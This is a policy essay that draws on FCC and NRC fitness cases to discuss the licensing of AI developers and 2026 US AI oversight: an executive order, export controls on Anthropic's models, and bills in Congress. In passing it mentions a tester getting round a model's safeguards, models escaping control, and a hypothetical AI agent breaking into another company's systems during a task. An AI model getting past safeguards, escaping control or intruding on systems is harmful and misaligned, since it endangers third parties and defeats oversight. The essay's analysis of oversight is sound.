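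The stations also had different records. The FCC had judged the Boston station's news, public affairs and local programming "mediocre to poor", but had made no new findings about the Los Angeles and New York stations. It had already agreed to let RKO present evidence of good programming at the thirteen stations still awaiting hearings, and Mikva held that RKO should be allowed to do the same for these two.

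RKO could not, however, reopen the finding that it had lacked candour in Boston, and the FCC could give that finding whatever weight it thought appropriate in the other cases. Mikva allowed that such a lack of candour might be incompatible with holding any licence, but the FCC would have to reach that conclusion itself, after hearing RKO.

The fact therefore applied automatically, but its consequence for each licence still had to be decided. This sensible division would suit findings about AI developers well.

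### The end of the RKO case

The FCC then took years to deal with the remaining stations. RKO agreed to sell KHJ-TV, but in April 1986 an FCC judge, Edward Kuhlmann, blocked the sale. Los Angeles Times' *Judge Rejects RKO Deal to Sell KHJ-TV* reported that he thought the sale would delay the inquiry into RKO's fitness at a crucial moment. The FCC restricts such sales in general, according to Broadcast Law Blog, because it does not want a wrongdoer to profit from selling what is seen as a government asset.

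In August 1987 Kuhlmann ruled against RKO on two television stations, including KHJ-TV, and twelve radio stations. Time's *Turning Off RKO's Licenses* quoted him as saying that no earlier FCC case presented "dishonesty comparable to RKO's", and valued RKO's assets at $750 million or more. RKO appealed, calling the decision "extraordinary in the number of its errors", according to the Los Angeles Times' *RKO Appeals Revocation of Its Broadcast Licenses* (1987).

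The FCC never carried out that ruling in full. In July 1988, with RKO's fitness still unresolved, it let Disney buy KHJ-TV. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Disney would pay $218.6 million to RKO and $105.4 million to Fidelity Television, the investor group that had been trying to win the licence since 1965. RKO also sold its other stations and had left broadcasting by 1991.

RKO seems to have lost only its Boston licence outright. It kept running its stations while the cases continued, which gave it a strong financial reason to prolong them. The more licences a regulator ties to one finding, the more a company gains by delaying that finding. A body licensing AI developers would face the same problem unless it could restrict a developer's activities while a case was pending. Such restrictions would raise the same due process questions as Hesai's case.

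### The 1986 policy and its widening in 1990

The FCC adopted its first comprehensive character policy at the end of 1985 and published it in 1986. The policy focused on whether an applicant would tell the FCC the truth and obey its rules. Breaches of the Communications Act or of FCC rules and policies counted directly. Other misconduct normally counted only if a court or agency had already ruled on it, and only if it fell into one of three groups:

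- fraudulent statements to government agencies
- crimes involving false statements or dishonesty
- violations of antitrust or other competition law connected with broadcasting.

As an exception, the FCC might consider misconduct before another body had ruled on it if the misconduct would "shock the conscience".

According to the D.C. Circuit's *Alden Communications Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1990), the FCC also stopped comparing rival applicants' characters because it could no longer justify the cost. Applicants still had to be fit to hold a licence, but they could no longer gain an advantage by showing that a rival was slightly less honest.

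The narrower policy lasted about four years. Representative John Dingell pressed the FCC to reconsider it, and in January 1990 the chairman, Alfred Sikes, agreed that it was too lax. He wrote that there was "no scarcity of law-abiding citizens interested in being broadcast licensees" (Los Angeles Times, 1990). That argument is much weaker for frontier AI, which has few developers.

In May 1990 the FCC decided that any felony conviction was relevant, because someone willing to commit a serious crime might also be willing to break FCC rules. It chose to weigh mitigating factors in each case rather than rank felonies by seriousness. These factors included how deliberate, frequent, recent and serious the misconduct was, whether managers or owners took part, what they had done to put it right, and how well the company had otherwise complied with FCC rules.

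The D.C. Circuit upheld this policy in *Contemporary Media*. Michael Rice owned three companies that ran five radio stations. After his arrest for sexually abusing children, the companies told the FCC that he had no part in running them. A Missouri court convicted him of twelve felonies in 1994. The FCC found that he had remained extensively involved, and it revoked all the licences. The companies argued that his crimes were unrelated to broadcasting. Judge Garland replied that any felony is relevant when a regulator depends on its licensees' honesty, though it may not be decisive.

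All of Rice's stations were at stake in one hearing, he owned every share, and the companies had notice of both issues, so the FCC could apply its findings to every licence at once. RKO had won a separate hearing for Los Angeles and New York because the FCC had skipped those procedural steps. That ruling did not prevent a finding of unfitness from extending to several licences.

### Three Mile Island Unit 1

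The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether misconduct at one reactor made a company unfit to run the reactor next to it. In March 1979 an accident badly damaged Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Unit 1 was shut down for refuelling at the time, and the NRC ordered it to stay shut until the operator, Metropolitan Edison, showed that it could run the reactor safely.

The inquiry lasted nearly six years and included more than 155 days of hearings. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), the commissioners treated competence and integrity separately. Competence meant having the staff, resources and organization to operate the reactor safely. They found integrity harder to define, and settled on candour, truthfulness, willingness to follow the rules and acceptance of responsibility for public safety. Evidence had to be rationally connected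 to running a nuclear plant safely, and the commissioners would consider the whole pattern of behaviour, including what the company had done to correct its mistakes.

The evidence on integrity was unfavourable. Operators had cheated in licensing exams after the accident, and in some cases management was at first reluctant to admit it. Staff at Unit 2 had allegedly falsified tests of how much coolant was leaking before the accident. In a criminal case arising from those allegations, Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one count and did not contest six others. NRC staff also concluded that an engineer had suffered discrimination for raising safety concerns during the clean-up.

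The NRC nevertheless allowed Unit 1 to restart, mainly because different people were now in charge. A sister company, GPU Nuclear, had replaced Metropolitan Edison as the operator in 1982. Eight of its twelve senior staff and 235 of its 435 key personnel had joined the group after the accident. The training department had grown from seven people to 55. The NRC also barred most of those who had operated Unit 2 before the accident from holding responsible posts at Unit 1 without NRC approval, and it required GPU Nuclear to keep a safety committee of outside directors.

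If the managers were the problem, replacing them is good evidence that it has been fixed, but it doesn't show that the owner has changed. The same parent company still owned the plant. Its president, Herman Dieckamp, remained in office and on GPU Nuclear's board while a licensing board was still considering whether he had given a congressman an accurate account of the accident. The commissioners decided that this did not justify keeping the reactor shut. They had better evidence for their judgment about the changes at the plant, which they had examined in detail.

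### Five questions for a licensing body

From these cases, a body that licensed AI developers could draw a test of trustworthiness that overlaps heavily with debarment's mitigating factors:

- **Relevance:** does the misconduct bear on whether the developer will report honestly and follow the rules of its licence?
- **Candour:** did it tell the regulator what the regulator needed to know, including facts that nobody had asked for?
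- **Management:** did its leaders take part in the misconduct or tolerate it, and are they still in charge?
- **Time:** is the conduct recent enough to predict how the developer will behave now?
- **Repair:** has it made changes that an outsider can check, or only promised them?

Suppose that two years ago a developer's security chief hid the theft of a model's weights from the licensing body. The theft might show only that the developer's security was poor, but the concealment would be direct evidence about whether the developer could be trusted. If the directors had reported the concealment as soon as they found out, dismissed the security chief and paid for an outside audit, the licensing body could reasonably renew the licence with conditions. If they had known all along, a new security policy would do little to restore trust. The FCC likewise gave little weight to General Tire's assurances,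 because the company offered them after it had been caught.

### Whether character invites arbitrary or political judgment

"Character" is vague enough to let officials punish a company they dislike and call it a licensing decision. RKO's case gave critics of the character standard some support. Commissioner Quello (1980), in *Concurring Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello*, called the first RKO decision a "gross injustice", noting that the FCC had overruled its own judge and Broadcast Bureau. The D.C. Circuit later rejected two of the three grounds for that decision.

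The 1986 policy addressed much of this criticism by limiting which facts officials could use. They could not act on rumours, because another body had to have already ruled on the misconduct, or on mere disapproval of a company's behaviour, because the misconduct had to bear on its truthfulness. If the FCC's approach had governed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials could have counted a proven lie about what Claude could do against the company, but not its public criticism of the government.

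The answer is incomplete, because officials can widen the list, as the FCC did in 1990, and they still have to weigh the factors. The FCC's Enforcement Bureau argued that Joseph Armstrong, who owned a Tennessee radio station, was unfit because of his 2016 conviction for a false statement on his tax return. In 2023 an FCC judge, Jane Halprin, applied the same eight mitigating factors and let him keep the licence because the crime was isolated and he had served his sentence, according to Wiley Rein's *ALJ Declines To Rubber Stamp EB Position On License Revocation* (2023). She had reached a similar result in 2022 for a former speaker of the Alabama House with six felony convictions.

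Published factors at least give a court something to enforce. In *Contemporary Media*, Garland contrasted the FCC's careful reasoning with a 1983 case in which the Interstate Commerce Commission had revoked a licence because the owner had committed murder and a drug offence. The D.C. Circuit reversed the revocation, despite the gravity of the crimes, because the agency had ignored its own standards for judging fitness.

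## Executive Order 14409: voluntary review that can work like a licence

The FCC had power over RKO because broadcasters need a licence to go on air. AI developers can release a model without one, and the federal review of new models that President Trump set up on 2 June 2026 was voluntary. But by the end of the month, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had held back a release at officials' request.

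### The text of the order

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to do two jobs, according to the text on the White House website. They had to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a framework under which a developer could choose to:

- find out from the government whether a model still in development is covered
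- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government select those partners, whose early access is meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see them.

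The 30 days end when the selected partners receive the model. The order sets no waiting period between then and public release, and it gives nobody the power to block release to the partners or the public. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, wrote that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for the draft hours before it was due to begin, amid concern that voluntary review could become licensing.

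The final text tries to rule that out by stating that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause, standard in executive orders, states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer cannot sue under it to dispute a designation.

Developers cannot opt out of one part of the process, the NSA's oversight (Breaking Defense, 2026). Tillipman noted that the NSA director can designate a model whether or not its developer asked. The NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so this power probably matters most once outsiders can use the model.

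### The civilian testers

The government already had an office for this work, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements that date from 2024, when it had a different name. On 5 May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models.

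Under the order, the institute that houses CAISI is only one of the bodies that other officials consult. About a week after Trump signed it, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its reviews while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Even before the order, the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

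### The export-control order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to block every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

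Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The department had already used such letters to restrict Nvidia's sales to China (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), nobody had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

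The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the letter. An outside tester, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the weakness was serious and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right.

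The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it odd that Commerce had cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in specified countries but applied the restriction to foreign nationals of every country. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers, not its weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The House had passed a bill in January to cover remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not.

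Some arguments supported Commerce's position. Foreign companies can question a model in bulk and train their own models on the answers, which Anthropic itself has often warned about. Rozenshtein added that some answers might count as controlled technology if they helped people build tools for cyberattacks. He thought the legal framework was at least plausible, but that a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards really were inadequate.

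Commerce first restored access for trusted partners that it did not name, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that public access resumed the next day. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) argues that the government used a blunt tool because it had no standard process for assessing such risks and no proportionate remedies.

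Commerce had relied on export law rather than Executive Order 14409, whose voluntary framework did not yet exist. The disclaimer in section 3 limits only what that section authorizes, so officials could impose a licence requirement under another law ten days later without contradicting it.

### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress quoted the company as saying it did this at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the change as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

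No law stopped OpenAI from going ahead on 26 June. The request also went further than the order, which has no provision for delaying public release once trusted partners have a model. But Fable and Mythos were still offline that day, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused.

Fear may not be the whole explanation, because OpenAI favours stronger oversight. On the day Trump signed the order, the company called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. A company can support a testing law and still dislike negotiating each release in private.

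### The framework that officials kept private

Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went over the final version with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

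Some of the framework's contents can be predicted from the order, which called for rules to govern confidentiality, security and intellectual property while the government has a model. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. The threshold is classified, and the government has not published the names of the trusted partners or the criteria for choosing them. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) counts about 100 organizations that had early access by August.

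The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". More than two dozen organizations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump to publish the framework in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

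Secrecy about the tests is easy to defend, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to hide what it can do. Tillipman and De Mooy both accepted that some testing has to stay confidential. But officials could publish much of the rest. De Mooy pointed out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its own methods classified. She proposed a maximum review period, after which the developer could release its model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Developers would also get written reasons and an appeal, and the government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed and the results.

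### A label for a model

The NSA director's designation of a model is a finding that its cyber capabilities exceed the threshold. Tillipman called this a classified "risk label" and warned against mistaking it for a seal of approval. It is also not a finding about the developer's trustworthiness.

Suppose two developers build models that pass the threshold. One guards its weights well and reports its test results honestly, while the other has kept a theft secret from its customers. Both models receive the same designation. A third developer, whose managers are no more honest than the second's, might escape designation because its model is bad at hacking.

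Taking part in the review shows a little more about a company, because it has let officials examine its model. De Mooy thought the government could encourage participation by letting companies say that their models had successfully completed the security review. That claim would be misleading unless the private framework defines success, because the order contains no pass mark. A contracting officer could fairly treat participation as a sign of cooperation, but not as evidence that the model is safe or that the company told the truth.

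The label can still help a developer's sales. The order also directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help other agencies, states, rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". It tells budget officials to look for grant money for applicants developing AI that finds software flaws, but does not require those applicants to take part in the review.

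In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) had recommended reviewing developers instead of individual models, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan did for regulation in general. That would determine only whom officials examine, and officials would still need a separate test of developers' honesty.

### Three routes to a contract condition

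Tillipman argued that the government can make the review compulsory for its suppliers without a licensing law, by putting participation into the terms on which it buys AI. She described three routes, from the most formal to the least.

Congress could pass a statute requiring agencies to buy only models that have been through the review. Her precedent is section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied. Other large buyers began asking for the same documents, and many vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions, so the rule also changed products that the government never bought.

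**Executive rule.** The President can sign an order, and officials can turn it into contract terms through memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), changes to the FAR or temporary departures from it. They have already done this with an order on "woke AI", aimed at what the administration sees as political bias in models. OMB followed the order with a memorandum on "unbiased AI principles". The Department of Energy then told its contracting officers to put a clause on the principles into applicable contracts, made compliance "material" to award and payment, and warned that a breach could end the contract.

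**Individual solicitation.** An agency can write participation into a single request for bids. It could make participation a floor, which would have automatic effect by excluding any bidder that had not taken part. It could instead make participation what Tillipman calls a discriminator, which would have evidentiary effect by earning a bidder a better rating. The agency can switch between the two in its next solicitation. A contracting officer could also consider participation when deciding whether a company is responsible, if participation bears on the company's security or controls.

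The solicitation route needs the least authority and attracts the least attention. It could also be unfair, because officials mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of discussions about the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). If an agency gave credit for taking part in the framework, such a company could lose a contract for staying out of a process whose terms it had never seen. The company could protest the solicitation, but probably could not get a ruling on the classified benchmark.

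The energy department's clause is good evidence that officials can turn an executive order into a contract condition without Congress, but weaker evidence that they will do so with Executive Order 14409. The "woke AI" order was about government use of AI from the start, whereas Executive Order 14409 does not mention contract conditions. Tillipman gave no example of a solicitation that rewarded participation in the new review, which was three weeks old when she wrote. She expects it to develop as FedRAMP did, from policy guidance into a practical requirement and eventually a statute. Her other example, the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme for contractors, also became a contract requirement, but industry narrowed it and delayed it for years.

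An agreement from March 2026 supports her view that agencies will rely on a central tester. In it, CAISI agreed to support AI evaluation for USAi, the GSA platform where agencies try out and adopt models. Few purchasing offices have the staff, equipment or classified information to measure a model's cyber capabilities themselves. However, the agreement predates the order and concerns CAISI's evaluations, not the NSA's designations.

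### A memorandum that judges companies

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The Congressional Research Service summarized its aims as getting the best models to national security staff quickly and ensuring that the models are reliable, controllable and operate within the law and government policy. According to Tillipman, defence and intelligence agencies must also, where the law allows, end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts on which such a company is a subcontractor.

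Unlike the NSA's designation, this requires judging whether a company's conduct fits the government's policies. An honest developer could fail that test by openly refusing certain uses of its model, as Anthropic did. A grant-making agency would therefore learn little from the result about whether the developer reports its research truthfully.

### How the terms reach subcontractors

These terms can affect a developer even if it never signs a federal contract. The energy department's clause applies to subcontractors at every tier. Under a narrower clause, the main contractor must still certify that it complies with its contract. A materially false certification can expose it to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, so it will want matching promises from its suppliers.

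Suppose a consulting firm runs a help desk for an agency and uses a developer's model over the internet. If the agency required the firm to use only models that had been through the federal review, the firm would have to ask the developer for proof. The firm might also ask for incident reports, cooperation with audits and a promise not to train on government data. The developer could refuse, but it would lose the firm's federal business, and perhaps the firm's other business too if the firm preferred one model for everything.

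### Whether the review is a de facto licence

The Center for American Progress conceded that no single step had created a licensing system but argued that the steps together amounted to one. It said the administration now sets the standards, decides who gets early access and tells companies when they may release. The administration replies that the order forbids mandatory licensing. It says it used export controls once, reluctantly, against a company that would not deal with a serious weakness.

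Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to Fable and Mythos. OpenAI never needed a licence, but it did need the government's goodwill. Needing goodwill can affect a release date in the same way, but it leaves no written decision that a company could challenge. HSF Kramer's lawyers likewise thought the main question for industry was how voluntary the review could be after the export controls.

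Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. This helps the administration's case, because a licensing system would cover every such model. It also strengthens the suspicion that officials singled out a company they were already fighting in court, especially because Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that he had been right to exclude it. The licensing charge fairly describes how two releases went in the summer of 2026. Whether it also describes a permanent system is harder to prove, because the framework that would settle the matter is private.

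The administration's public emphasis changed in the autumn. Crowell & Moring said the September accord with six AI companies moved in the opposite direction from the June order. Besides the outside audits, the signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. CNA reported that on 3 December officials and the companies set dates for some of these steps, including a first board committee meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

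The accord concerns how a company controls its models, so a contracting officer could learn more about the developer from an audit under it than from an NSA designation. But the accord leaves the June order and the Commerce Department's export powers in place, so officials could still send another developer the kind of letter Anthropic received.

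## Bills in Congress: licensing the assessors or approving the model

The voluntary federal review of new models rests on an executive order, which any president can withdraw and Congress could replace with a statute. Hashim and colleagues compared the three bills they considered serious in December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth proposal, which Anthropic had been circulating privately, leaked in October.

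The FRONTIER proposal would have officials license private assessors, who would then judge the largest developers, while the MONITOR proposal would have officials approve each advanced model before its release.

None of the four bills is law. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. President Trump has also bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

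### Three tiers of developer

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
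|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and file a disclosure statement |
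| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organization |

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must explain, among other things, which capabilities the developer considers dangerous, how it tests for them, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

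A large developer would not be allowed to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a disclosure statement, which makes the statement a little like a licence. But the developer would only have to pay a fee and supply its names, addresses, contacts and major owners. Commerce would publish a list of the companies that had filed, and a careless buyer could mistake a listing for approval.

Commerce may raise the thresholds but not lower them. It must take into account improvements in algorithms, but these are mostly a reason to lower the computing threshold, because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing. A dangerous model trained with little computing could therefore fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

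### What the assessors would judge

The bill uses two kinds of outside examiner. Every large developer must hire an annual auditor to check whether it has substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no federal licence. Breaking the framework can cost a developer up to $1 million a day, so developers might limit what they promise in it.

An independent verification organization (IVO) would judge whether the promises were good enough. It would assess the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to identified risks, including risks from models used only internally. It would report to the developer and Commerce at the same time, at least every six months.

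This is mainly a finding about a company, so it is close to the company-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan favoured. An IVO that visited every few months could notice, for example, that a developer had cut its security team, even if the developer had released nothing new.

The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. An IVO would therefore have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its dangers. On a literal reading, a model that promised enormous medical advances could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful model.

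To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would check that developers fixed problems. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. The second requirement is very demanding for such a young field, and perhaps no IVO would qualify if the Under Secretary applied it literally.

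An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, it lost its independence, or it departed from its plan in a way that impaired its work. It would also lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to follow its advice.

### After an adverse assessment

Suppose an IVO reports that a developer has too few safeguards on the AI agents it uses for its own research, though no catastrophe is imminent. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that answer. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send Commerce an account of the findings and publish a redacted copy with a summary.

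The developer may meanwhile release its next model. The bill penalizes it for refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting the findings, but not for receiving a bad report. Commerce has to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which might close some of this gap. Otherwise, the pressure on the developer to act on a bad report comes from embarrassment and the worry that a court might later read it.

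If the IVO finds that inadequate mitigation poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### The emergency power

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model, with or without an IVO's referral. The steps are:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
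2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons and the facts behind them.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

At the hearing, the developer gets to see all the information the Secretary relied on. The Secretary must show "adequate evidence", the phrase federal contracting rules use for suspending a contractor. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, and no court can review the order until it becomes final, except on constitutional claims. A federal court in Washington could then set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully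 could go to prison for up to ten years.

This procedure is fuller than the one Anthropic received in June 2026, when Commerce's letter gave no details of the danger. But a company could still be restricted for more than six weeks before a judge can look at the evidence, which is a long time when its competitors keep releasing models.

The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export law to restrict a model for a different stated reason, such as keeping it from a foreign military. The clause would conflict with a bill from Representative Ted Lieu that gives a similar shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress passed both without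 reconciling them, it could be unclear to developers which department's finding counted.

### Trahan's revision

The July text would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. A longer June draft went further. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

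On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised version, which would turn the federal rules into a minimum and let states keep more protective laws. Her office had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim and colleagues reported that the revision had no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte had not formally joined it, though Trahan was still talking to him. The tiers, IVO duties and emergency orders described here come from the July text, and the revision may change them.

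The revision affects whether a single finding can suffice, because with a federal floor a developer could pass its federal assessment and fail a stricter one in California. California has already passed one law on independent verification organizations and another creating a registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CCIA, the technology trade association, wants one national rulebook partly to avoid conflicting assessments. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on its own assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI.

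### Approval by officials: MONITOR and SAFE AI

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues called this a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on IVOs to assess the model, but officials would decide whether the developer could release it. If they withheld approval, the developer with weak safeguards on its internal agents could not publish the bad report and launch anyway.

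Schiff argues for compulsory rules because voluntary restraint does not last. At a conference in October, he described a collective action problem in which companies that take more care risk falling behind those that take less, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. That is a good reason to bind every developer to the same rules, but not a reason to prefer approval of each model over a duty to satisfy an assessor, which would bind them equally.

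Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only bipartisan bill of the three. Jacobs said companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

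Under the discussion draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities. Hashim and colleagues judged this the strongest of the three bills, but saw delay as its biggest problem. Although the emergency powers would start almost at once, most other measures would take 18 months.

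The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems while carrying out an ordinary task, its developer might have to pay even if nobody at the developer had wanted the break-in. This liability gives developers a reason to exceed the minimum standards. But a judgment against a developer would not show that it was dishonest, so a debarring official should hesitate to treat the judgment as proof of bad character.

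### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft would also require outside evaluators to review developers and their models. The evaluators would register with Commerce and have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But they would not need a licence. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. He quoted the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

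Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term, foreseeable danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from control. The harm would have to exceed roughly the same thresholds as in FRONTIER. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

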